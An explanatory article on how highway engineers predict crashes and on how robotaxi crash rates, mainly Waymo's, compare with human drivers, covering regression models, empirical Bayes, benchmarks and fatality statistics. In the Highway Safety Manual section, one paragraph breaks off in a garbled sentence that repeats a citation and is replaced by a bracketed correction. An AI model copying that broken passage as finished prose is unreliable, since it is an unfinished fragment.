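# Crash risk and crash prediction when self-driving and human-driven vehicles share the road

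## What is mixed traffic, and how are crashes predicted?

Mixed traffic is traffic in which self-driving cars, cars that assist a human driver and conventional cars share the road. Phoenix, San Francisco, Wuhan and a growing number of other cities have had it daily since the early 2020s, when taxi companies there began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

Highway engineers and the companies that build automated vehicles are both interested in the safety of mixed traffic. Crashes killed an estimated 39,345 people in the United States in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The companies expect their vehicles to reduce that number. Highway engineers have worked for decades to reduce it by changing roads. They predict where crashes will happen, using equations that statisticians fit to past crash records,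 and then change the road there. To understand the two efforts together, a reader needs to know what kinds of automation are on the road and how the equations work.

### Levels of automation

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, publishes a scale that sorts driving systems by how much of the driving they do and what they leave to a person. Most of the industry uses this scale, as does the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety.

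| Level | What the system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes for a moment | Drives | Blind spot warning, automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Drives | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Drives, watching the road throughout | Lane centering plus adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Drives within set conditions | Takes over on request | Traffic-jam systems on a few private cars |
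| 4 | Drives within set conditions | Nothing | Robotaxis |
| 5 | Drives anywhere | Nothing | None on sale |

Between Level 2 and Level 4, the driver changes from a person to the automated system, a change that is easy to miss from the level numbers. Systems at Level 2 and below only assist the driver. A Level 2 car may hold its lane and keep its distance for an hour without correction, but the person behind the wheel is still the driver and has to notice a fire engine parked across the lane. Brand names have added to the confusion. Despite its name, Tesla's Autopilot, which reached customers in the mid-2010s, was a Level 2 system.

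A Level 4 vehicle's automated system does all of the driving, including responding when a sensor fails or the road turns out to be blocked, so passengers can sleep and the car can travel empty. The system works only within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions it is built for. The company that runs the cars can change this domain. In November 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, removed freeways from its cars' domain after several of them had driven into closed lanes, but the cars kept operating on city streets.

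Level 3 fits neither description well. The system drives, but only until it hands the task back to a person, who has to be ready to take over. Honda announced the first such car in 2021 and few models have followed, so Level 3 cars make up a small share of today's traffic.

### How many there are

Waymo runs the largest American self-driving fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) used recall filings to put it at 4,488 vehicles at the end of November, apparently every car the company has. Recall filings also give a fair picture of the fleet's growth, because manufacturers must state how many vehicles a defect affects. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covered 1,212 vehicles running software from before November 2024. NHTSA (2026) recorded 3,871 of the company's fifth-generation driving systems in a June 2026 recall. *Waymo plans to quintuple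 its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027.

These cars are concentrated in a few cities. Waymo's service was open in 14 US cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo does not publish a count for each city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) relays Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 vehicles in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver. Phoenix has a slightly larger service area than San Francisco, so San Francisco has well over twice as many Waymo cars per square mile.

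Chinese companies run fleets of similar size. Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a stock-exchange filing, reports 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. WeRide's *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) reports more than 2,300 robotaxis a month later, about 600 of them in the Middle East. They are part of a Level 4 fleet of about 4,100 vehicles, which also includes buses and street sweepers. *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October and covered about 34 million automated kilometers in the third quarter.

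Waymo, Pony AI and WeRide together have roughly 9,500 robotaxis. The United States alone has more than 280 million registered vehicles, and fewer than two in every 100,000 of them are Waymo's. A better measure for safety purposes is self-driving vehicles' share of all vehicle-miles driven on a given road, which research papers call the penetration rate. Robotaxis operate for long hours each day, so their share of miles is higher than their share of registrations, and in central San Francisco it is much higher than the national figure. Across any whole state or country, their share of miles is still very small.

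Driver assistance, by contrast, is common. The Congressional Research Service describes Level 0 features such as automatic emergency braking as widely implemented and Level 1 features as available in many vehicles, and says Level 2 has been on sale in private cars for about a decade. WeRide, for example, reports delivering more than 100,000 sets of its Level 2 and Level 3 system to carmakers, about 25 times the number of Level 4 vehicles it has on the road. So the typical encounter in mixed traffic today is between two human drivers, one or both of whom may have a computer controlling the accelerator and brakes at that moment, and nobody outside the car can tell.

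### Counting crashes

A road agency judges how dangerous a road segment or intersection is by first counting the crashes that police reported there in one year. The count means little without exposure, which is the amount of driving during which a crash could have happened. Analysts usually measure exposure in vehicle-miles. Ten thousand vehicles a day over one mile of road make 3.65 million vehicle-miles a year. If 20 crashes happened in a tenth of that driving instead, the crash rate would be ten times as high. For a fleet of cars, analysts divide the number of crashes by the miles the fleet drove.

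Even with exposure settled, a single year's count is a poor guide, because crashes are rare and chance moves the count around. (Their rarity is also why some researchers count near-collisions instead, with what they call surrogate safety measures.) Take a mile of rural road that averages 2.67 crashes a year over the long run. The simplest model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently of one another at a steady average rate μ. The probability of exactly y crashes in a year is

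P(y) = e^(−μ) × μ^y / y!

With μ at 2.67, about 7% of years have no crashes and about 13% have five or more, even though the road is the same. An agency that rebuilt the road after a year with five crashes and took credit for a year with none would be reacting to random variation.

Poisson regression relates a site's average crash count, μ, to its features. The analyst collects crash counts, traffic and geometry for hundreds or thousands of road segments, then finds the equation for μ that makes the recorded counts most probable. The Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean, which causes trouble. It implies that crash counts at sites with identical recorded features should differ only by chance, with a spread determined entirely by the mean.

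Real crash counts spread more widely than that, because the database leaves things out. One segment has a hidden driveway just over a crest; another has a bar at the end of it. This extra variation between sites is overdispersion. The usual remedy is negative binomial regression, in which every site has its own long-run average, and those averages scatter around the equation's prediction in the shape of a gamma distribution. The variance of the counts becomes

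variance = μ + k × μ²

where k, the overdispersion parameter, measures how much sites with the same prediction really differ. If k is zero the model collapses back into the Poisson. An analyst who fits a Poisson model to overdispersed data will often get reasonable coefficients but will be far too sure of them. The parameter k does a second job as well, in deciding how far to trust a site's own record.

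### The prediction equation

The standard US reference for predicting crashes is the Highway Safety Manual. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) first published it in 2010 and added a supplement for freeways and ramps in 2014. The National Academies' *Quantitative Safety Analyses for Highway Applications* (2025) describes the work on a second edition, which AASHTO had scheduled for 2025. The constants below come from the 2010 edition. The new edition has different equations for rural two-lane roads, but the structure of the method is much the same.

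Its core is the safety performance function, a regression equation that gives the yearly crashes to expect at a site from its traffic and a few basic features. For a segment of rural two-lane road the 2010 equation is

N = AADT × L × 365 × 10⁻⁶ × e^(−0.312)

AADT stands for annual average daily traffic, the number of vehicles that pass on an average day in both directions together, and L is the length in miles. The first four factors amount to exposure in millions of vehicle-miles a year. The last, e^(−0.312), is about 0.732, so the equation comes down to a flat rate of 0.732 crashes per million vehicle-miles. For one mile with 10,000 vehicles a day,

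N = 3.65 × 0.732 ≈ 2.67 crashes a year.

On this type of road, predicted crashes rise in proportion to traffic, but this isn't true at every type of site. For a rural three-legged intersection with a stop sign on the side road, the 2010 Manual raises the main road's traffic to the power 0.79, so doubling that traffic multiplies the predicted crashes by about 1.73.

The figure of 2.67 applies to base conditions, meaning a straight, level road with 12-foot lanes, 6-foot paved shoulders, five driveways per mile and no lighting. Few real roads match these conditions, so analysts multiply the figure by a crash modification factor for each feature that differs. At this traffic volume, 10-foot lanes have a factor of about 1.17, which raises the prediction by about 17%, and centerline rumble strips have a factor of 0.94, which lowers it by 6%. The prediction for a road with both is 2.67 × 1.17 ×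 0.94, or about 2.94 crashes a year. Multiplying the factors assumes that narrow lanes increase crashes by the same proportion with or without rumble strips. Nobody has tested this kind of assumption for most combinations of features.

Engineers use the term "crash modification factor" for two things, which has caused some confusion. It can mean a correction inside the prediction equation, as it does here, or the measured effect of a treatment, such as a certain kind of signal cutting crashes by a fifth. The National Academies explain that the second edition keeps the name for treatment effects and renames the corrections "adjustment factors".

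The last multiplier adjusts the prediction for local conditions. Researchers fitted the national equations to data from a few states, and crash totals elsewhere are higher or lower because of climate, deer, driving habits, or the amount of damage that a driver must report. An agency therefore picks a sample of its own sites (the 2010 Manual suggests 30 to 50, with at least 100 crashes a year between them) and divides the number of crashes recorded there by the number the equations predict. If the sites had 120 crashes against a prediction of 100, the local calibration factor is 1.20, and the agency multiplies every prediction for that type of road by it. The Manual advises recalculating the factor every two or three years. The new equations in the second edition came from separate research projects, so the editors similarly rescaled many of them to data from a single state.

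The whole prediction then reads

predicted crashes = safety performance function × modification factors × calibration factor.

To divide the predicted total by type of crash, the Manual mostly relies on tables of fixed proportions. In the 2010 table for rural two-lane segments, about 14 percent of crashes are rear-end collisions. For the example road at base conditions, that means 0.38 a year, or about one every two and a half years. The Manual divides crashes by severity in a similar way on these roads, although the second edition adds separate equations for crashes with injuries. An agency with good records can substitute its own proportions.

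### Combining the prediction with the record

Suppose the example road has base conditions and a calibration factor of 1. The equation predicts 13.4 crashes over five years, and the police recorded 20. Both numbers give the agency evidence about the road's long-run average. The prediction is for a typical road of this type, so it doesn't account for the hidden driveway. The police count is from this road, but five unlucky years could have inflated it.

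Many ordinary two-lane roads have a record like 20 crashes against a prediction of 13.4. The overdispersion parameter for one mile of this road type is 0.236, which the variance formula converts to a standard deviation of about 7.5, so 20 is less than one standard deviation above the prediction. Under a Poisson model, the standard deviation would be only about 3.7. The same count would then be 1.8 standard deviations above the prediction and would look like good evidence of something wrong with the road.

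The empirical Bayes estimate is a weighted average of the two figures:

w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted)

estimate = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed

The weight is not a matter of taste. It follows from the negative binomial model: if the long-run averages of similar sites have a gamma distribution around the prediction, then this formula gives the mean of that distribution once the site's own count is known. Here w = 1 / (1 + 0.236 × 13.4), or about 0.24, and

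estimate = 0.24 × 13.4 + 0.76 × 20 ≈ 18.4 crashes in five years,

which is 3.7 a year. The record gets three quarters of the weight because five years on a busy road is a fair amount of evidence. After a single year, with a prediction of only 2.67, the weights would have been the other way round, with 61 percent on the prediction. A larger k also shifts weight toward the record, which makes sense: if similar roads differ a lot among themselves, their average says less about any one of them.

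Agencies use the estimate in two main ways. One is network screening, which means searching thousands of sites for those most worth an engineer's visit. Compare the example road with a quiet one of the same length that carries 2,000 vehicles a day, where the equation predicts 2.7 crashes in five years and the police recorded 6. Six crashes are weak evidence, so the empirical Bayes estimate for the quiet road is only 4.0. That is 1.3 more crashes than expected for a road of its type, while the busy road has an excess of 5.0. An agency with money for one project should therefore look at the busy road first, even though the quiet road has the higher crash rate, at 1.64 crashes per million vehicle-miles against 1.10.

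The second edition of the Manual goes further in this direction. According to the National Academies, it drops a screening measure that subtracted the prediction from the raw count without allowing for chance, and moves the "critical crash rate" to a section on measures for reporting and other purposes.

The other use is judging whether a treatment worked. Agencies tend to treat roads that have just had unusually many crashes, and the count usually falls afterward even without treatment, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Suppose the agency adds rumble strips to the busy road and the next five years bring 15 crashes, with traffic unchanged. Comparing 15 with the earlier 20 gives a 25 percent reduction. It is fairer to compare 15 with the 18.4 crashes the road would probably have had without the strips, which gives a reduction of about 18 percent. Either figure could occur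 by chance on a single road, so researchers pool results from many treated sites before they publish a crash modification factor, which other agencies then use in deciding where to spend their money.

Almost everything in this method describes the road. For a rural two-lane segment, the Manual's second edition adjusts the prediction for lane width, shoulders, curves and their banking, grades, driveways, rumble strips, passing lanes, two-way turning lanes, roadside design, lighting and automated speed enforcement. Speed enforcement is the factor most closely related to driver behavior, but the equation includes only whether the road has it. The Manual's chapter on human factors helps engineers work out why drivers make mistakes at a given place, but none of it enters the formula. Differences between one region's drivers and another's can affect the prediction only through the calibration factor,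 which also reflects regional differences in weather and deer populations.

The drivers are in the data, of course. *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways*, a paper *Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021)

[Correction: the paragraph just above broke off with a garbled sentence. The paragraph below replaces it and ends the section.]

*Traffic Density versus Rear-End Crash Risk on Freeways* (2021) points out that the Manual's predictive tools are largely statistical summaries of the drivers and vehicles of the recent past. The equation's constants, 0.732 crashes per million vehicle-miles and 0.236, reflect how those drivers and vehicles behaved, but no term describes who or what is driving.

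## Do self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers in today's traffic?

Waymo's cars crash about two thirds less often than human drivers in the best independent comparison. Other companies publish too little about their mileage for anyone to work out a comparable crash rate. Deaths are so rare per mile that even Waymo's record is only now becoming long enough to be informative about them.

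The independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 crash records that companies had sent to NHTSA for July 2021 through December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers dropped 239 of these because the car was off the public road, a person was driving it, or the event did not count as a crash (for instance, a parking gate had come down on the car). They also dropped two incidents whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

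They read all 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. Two of the three authors had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79, and kept all 159. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo car with nobody in the driver's seat.

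The researchers calculated the human crash rate from police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet go. They counted every vehicle in a crash, so a two-car collision counts twice. By this count, human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles over about 222 billion miles, while Waymo's cars had 1.28 over about 50 million. Waymo's rate was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

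| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

Austin's figure is based on only two crashes, so it means very little. The mix of cities has almost no effect on the total, even though Waymo did more than half its driving in Phoenix and human drivers did not. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's miles there gives about 192 expected crashes. Waymo had 64, a reduction of 67%.

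The human crash rate for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo drove mostly in the dense city, where crashes are more frequent. California's records may also lower the recorded human rate. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, point out in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that the state does not require police to enter crashes without injuries into its database. But Los Angeles uses the same database and has a much higher human rate, so the difference in location is probably the larger factor.

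The IIHS researchers also divided the crashes by type and by the number of vehicles involved. The rates are again per million miles.

| Crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran into the vehicle ahead (two vehicles) | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Vehicle behind ran into it (two vehicles) | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
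| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| All one-vehicle crashes | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| All two-vehicle crashes | 51 | 1.02 | 2.82 | 0.36 (0.28–0.48) |
| All crashes of three or more vehicles | 9 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.28 (0.15–0.55) |

Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the car ahead. Other drivers rear-ended them at 60% of the usual rate, but this reduction could be due to chance, because the interval for the rate ratio just includes 1 (no difference). The pedestrian and cyclist rows have too few crashes to support any conclusion.

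Waymos had crashes with injuries 81% less often than human drivers, but part of that difference has nothing to do with driving. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, whereas the Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Of those 31, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with somebody aboard.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own running comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. That is about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Austin's mileage has grown from half a million to 21 million, and Waymo's cars there had 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

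The reduction has stayed about the same as the cars have driven more miles. Kusano and colleagues (2023), also at Waymo, found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues later divided the crashes over 56.7 million miles by type in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*.

Waymo also counts crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and these are 82% less frequent too. A Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction. Empty miles still matter because, as Teoh and colleagues note, some of the benefit disappears if robotaxis add traffic. But at 18% of the human rate, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased.

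All of this evidence comes from surface streets. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and it plans to report them separately once it has.

Insurance records, which don't depend on police reports, show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re led in collaboration with Waymo. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of recent cars, many of which have automatic braking and similar aids, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

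### Which crashes count

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a crash. The IIHS researchers read 736 reports, 372 of which involved driverless Waymos. Over 50 million miles, those 372 amount to 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. If only the 25 that the researchers were sure a reasonable person would report are counted, the rate is 0.5 per million miles, an eighth of the human rate.

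Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the companies it names to report crashes in which an automated system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For the first four years, self-driving companies had to report practically any contact, so the reports include many very minor collisions. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

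NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) raised the threshold for reporting crashes, effective June 16, 2025. A company operating self-driving cars must still report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an airbag, requires a tow truck, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. It must report other crashes monthly if the damage will probably exceed $1,000. Below that amount, it must report a crash only if its car hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

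A gentle bump from behind at a red light therefore no longer appears in the record. This change alone should lower the number of reports per mile after June 2025, even if the cars drive no better than before. Most of the crashes it removes are ones in which someone else hit the robotaxi, so the share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi hit someone or something else should rise.

Many human drivers' crashes, by contrast, never reach a police database. Scanlon and colleagues cite federal estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of nonfatal injury crashes go unreported. San Francisco's health department compared hospital and police records and found no police report for even some severe injuries, including those of 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants.

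Researchers have two main ways to account for crashes that police never hear about. Waymo's analysts scale up the human injury rate. If police hear of only 68% of injury crashes, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68, or about 1.47 times as high. The IIHS researchers leave the human count unchanged and filter the robotaxi count, which requires judging whether each crash was reportable. To check their judgments, they looked for signs of police involvement in the crash reports and found them in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as possibly reportable and 16% of the rest. They think this suggests that they counted too many robotaxi crashes rather than too few.

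The comparison excludes 308 driverless Waymo crashes judged too minor to report. Those judgments would have to be badly wrong to change the overall result, since Waymo would match the human rate only if about 128 of the 308 were crashes that ordinary drivers do report. The San Francisco result is much more sensitive to such errors, because about 13 more crashes there would bring Waymo up to the human rate.

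### Which human drivers to compare with

A benchmark is the human crash rate that analysts compare with a self-driving fleet's. Scanlon and colleagues show that human drivers have 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the city. A benchmark that mixes the two is therefore too low for a fleet that drives only on surface streets, and it makes the fleet look worse than it is.

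Human crash rates also vary within a city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* describes an earlier study of a robotaxi service in San Francisco. During testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, customers' trips took them into busier districts, where the human crash rate was more than 30% above the average. Waymo therefore weights its benchmark by how many miles its cars drive in each part of a city.

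The effect shows up when Waymo's benchmarks for injury crashes are set beside the human rates in the IIHS study:

| City | IIHS human rate per million miles | Waymo's benchmark | Waymo's benchmark ÷ IIHS rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 1.4 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 5.3 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference between the two human crash rates. In San Francisco, the rates still differ by a factor of about 3.6 after the correction, presumably mostly because Waymo is compared with drivers in the dense city rather than the whole Bay Area. Waymo's claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends on that choice. With the IIHS rate, the reduction would be about 64% if corrected only for underreporting, and 47% with no correction. The size of the reduction in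 San Francisco is therefore quite uncertain, although Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in all three comparisons.

The benchmark can't be adjusted for time of day, because public mileage figures are annual averages. This matters because crashes are generally more frequent late at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. Waymo's cars may do more of their driving at night, which would make the benchmark too low, or they may be relatively worse in the dark. There is no way to tell without mileage by hour.

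Researchers from universities, insurers and self-driving car companies, including Teoh and Kidd from IIHS and Scanlon and Kusano from Waymo, wrote the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) to set out what a fair comparison requires. The checklist is the starting point for an international standard now in preparation. Its most important requirements are that both sides of a comparison use the same definition of a crash, similar driving conditions and the same units. The field's best-known dispute is about units.

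### The dispute over units

A 2024 assessment by Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, was less favorable to the robotaxi companies. According to Scanlon and colleagues, she used two human benchmarks. The first was the national rate of police-reported crashes, excluding interstates because robotaxis mostly drove on slower roads. The second came from the crash reports that ride-hailing companies file with California's Public Utilities Commission. Ride-hailing drivers are arguably a good benchmark because they do the same job as robotaxis.

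Waymo's researchers object that the national crash rate is calculated from the number of collisions, while a fleet's rate is calculated from the number of its cars involved. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one collision in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashed once in 100 miles would have a rate of 1 per 100 miles, so it would look twice as dangerous as the two drivers even though each of them crashed just as often.

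In 2022, American police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That makes 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's rate with 1.9 inflates its relative risk by about 78%. (The rate of 0.732 in the Highway Safety Manual's equation for rural roads also counts collisions, which suits a road agency but would be the wrong benchmark for a fleet.)

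The effect is large when combined with the difference in reporting. Comparing all 372 driverless Waymo reports in the IIHS data with the national collision rate would suggest that the cars crash four times as often as people. This isn't Cummings's calculation, but it shows how the same fleet can appear either four times or a third as dangerous as human drivers.

Waymo's researchers are right about units. They also object to the ride-hailing data because California has no standard for which crashes those companies must report, and the reports don't include severity. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't establish which group would have the lower crash rate if the data were better. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used the same kind of state filings and found that driverless Waymos in San Francisco crashed less often than human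 ride-hailing drivers.

Some critics would prefer a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon and colleagues cite Noah Goodall's estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at about two thirds of the overall rate. Waymo's ratio of 0.32 would be about half that rate, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of data.

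### Who does the counting

Until recently, Waymo's own staff did nearly all of the detailed work. A source quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* thought outside analysis would be more credible, but noted that the data were public and "no one else has picked up the baton."

IIHS has now done so, though not with entirely independent data. Its researchers classified the crashes and built the human benchmark, but Waymo wrote the crash descriptions and supplied the mileage. With 64 crashes, Waymo's cars would match the human rate only if they had driven about 16 million miles instead of the reported 50 million. California also collects mileage from companies with driverless permits, which provides a partial check. Unreported crashes would be harder to detect, but failing to report them is illegal, and the injury and airbag crashes that matter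 most usually leave other evidence.

### Fleets without a rate

The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox, which Amazon owns. Without mileage, these counts don't show how safe the cars are. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) concludes that it is impossible to know how often cars from companies other than Waymo crash.

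State filings allow a partial answer for Cruise. Chen and Shladover found that its driverless cars in San Francisco crashed significantly more often than human ride-hailing drivers. IIHS counts also suggest a high crash rate. Driverless Cruise cars had 38 police-reportable crashes in 2023 before the company stopped driverless service that October. At Waymo's crash rate for that year, it would take almost 22 million miles of driving to have 38 crashes, more than twice the distance Waymo drove. Cruise's service ended after a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her 20 feet toward the curb, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). GM closed the company in December 2024. Waymo's results don't apply to every company with driverless cars on the road.

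Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. Figures for its millions of private cars are no substitute, because a person is responsible for driving those cars. Baidu publishes how far its robotaxis drive in China, but the Standing General Order doesn't apply there, and outsiders have no comparable public list of crashes from which to calculate a crash rate.

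The simplest remedy would be to make companies report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly figures for each location that separate driverless from supervised miles. NHTSA had already rejected the idea in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), where it described the order as an early-warning system for finding defects and said that adding mileage would change its focus and increase the burden on companies. The agency can still ask for mileage when it investigates a particular company. It also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give supporters of mileage reporting another chance to argue for it.

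Researchers can compare the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports. The method can show that one type of crash makes up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but not whether the fleet crashes often.

### Deaths

About 1.20 people die on American roads for every 100 million vehicle-miles. If deaths happen at a rate r per mile, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing none in M miles as e^(−rM). A fleet with no deaths can claim a lower rate than human drivers with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which happens when

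M = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / (1.20 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles.

Waymo passed 250 million miles in 2026, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and was then struck and killed by another car. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but crash rates for both Waymo and human drivers count every crash a vehicle is involved in, regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed to show a lower death rate than human drivers rises to about 395 million miles, and with two, to about 525 million.

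The figure of 1.20 is a poor benchmark because it counts people killed rather than cars involved, and it includes rural highways. The IIHS data provide a better benchmark of 2.2 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, based on 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over the 222 billion miles. At that rate, about six fatal crashes would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

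Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistical result. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Probably no more than three of the crashes in its comparison were therefore fatal, although Waymo leaves out cases for which it couldn't get a police report. If human drivers would have had six fatal crashes, cars that were only as safe would have a 6% chance of two or fewer and a 15% chance of three or fewer, approximately. Waymo's record on deaths therefore looks better than the human average, but the difference could be luck.

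Because serious crashes are so few, it is also easy to reach the opposite conclusion. Miller (2026) quotes, and rejects as wrong, a report by the organization Impact NYC that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. Any such comparison depends on how "serious" is defined. In their federal reports through 2024, companies labeled two of Waymo's 64 police-reportable driverless crashes serious, in 50 million miles. Waymo's current count is about three in more than five times that distance, but it includes only crashes in which police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.

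Fatal crashes often differ in type from less serious ones, so the strong results for injuries don't settle whether self-driving cars have fewer fatal crashes. On the freeways that Scanlon and colleagues studied, single-vehicle crashes make up 6 to 12% of police-recorded crashes but 21 to 26% of fatal ones. A system could be excellent at avoiding rear-end collisions but no better than people at avoiding the rarer types of crash that are more often fatal.

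Scanlon and colleagues also calculated how many freeway miles a self-driving fleet would need to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a difference from human drivers in fatal crashes. If the fleet's true fatal crash rate were 75% below the human rate, it would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion miles, depending on the city. If the rate were only 25% lower, it would need 8.4 to 21.4 billion. The fleet would need fewer miles on city streets, because fatal crashes are more frequent there. Waymo added about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace it would reach a billion in early 2030, or sooner if its fleet grows as planned.

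## What kinds of crashes happen when self-driving and human-driven vehicles meet?

When a self-driving car and a human-driven car collide, the human driver has usually run into the self-driving car, which was often standing still. Self-driving cars rarely hit the car ahead, run off the road or turn across oncoming traffic. These patterns describe each type's share of crashes, and several well-known findings about self-driving cars come from confusing that share with how often crashes happen.

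### The early Californian reports

California has required companies that test automated cars on its roads to report every crash that damages property or injures someone. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) analyzed all 26 reports filed between September 2014 and March 2017. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, filed 22 of them. Every car had a trained driver behind the wheel.

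Rear-end collisions made up 62% of the crashes, nearly always with the test car in front, compared with NHTSA's estimate of about 30% for conventional cars. Because these figures are shares of all crashes, the rear-end share rises if a car stops having other kinds of crashes, even when other drivers hit it no more often than before. Favarò and colleagues preferred this explanation and warned against reading the figures as a doubled probability. However, the paper also concludes that such collisions happened twice as often to automated cars, and people usually repeat the finding in that form.

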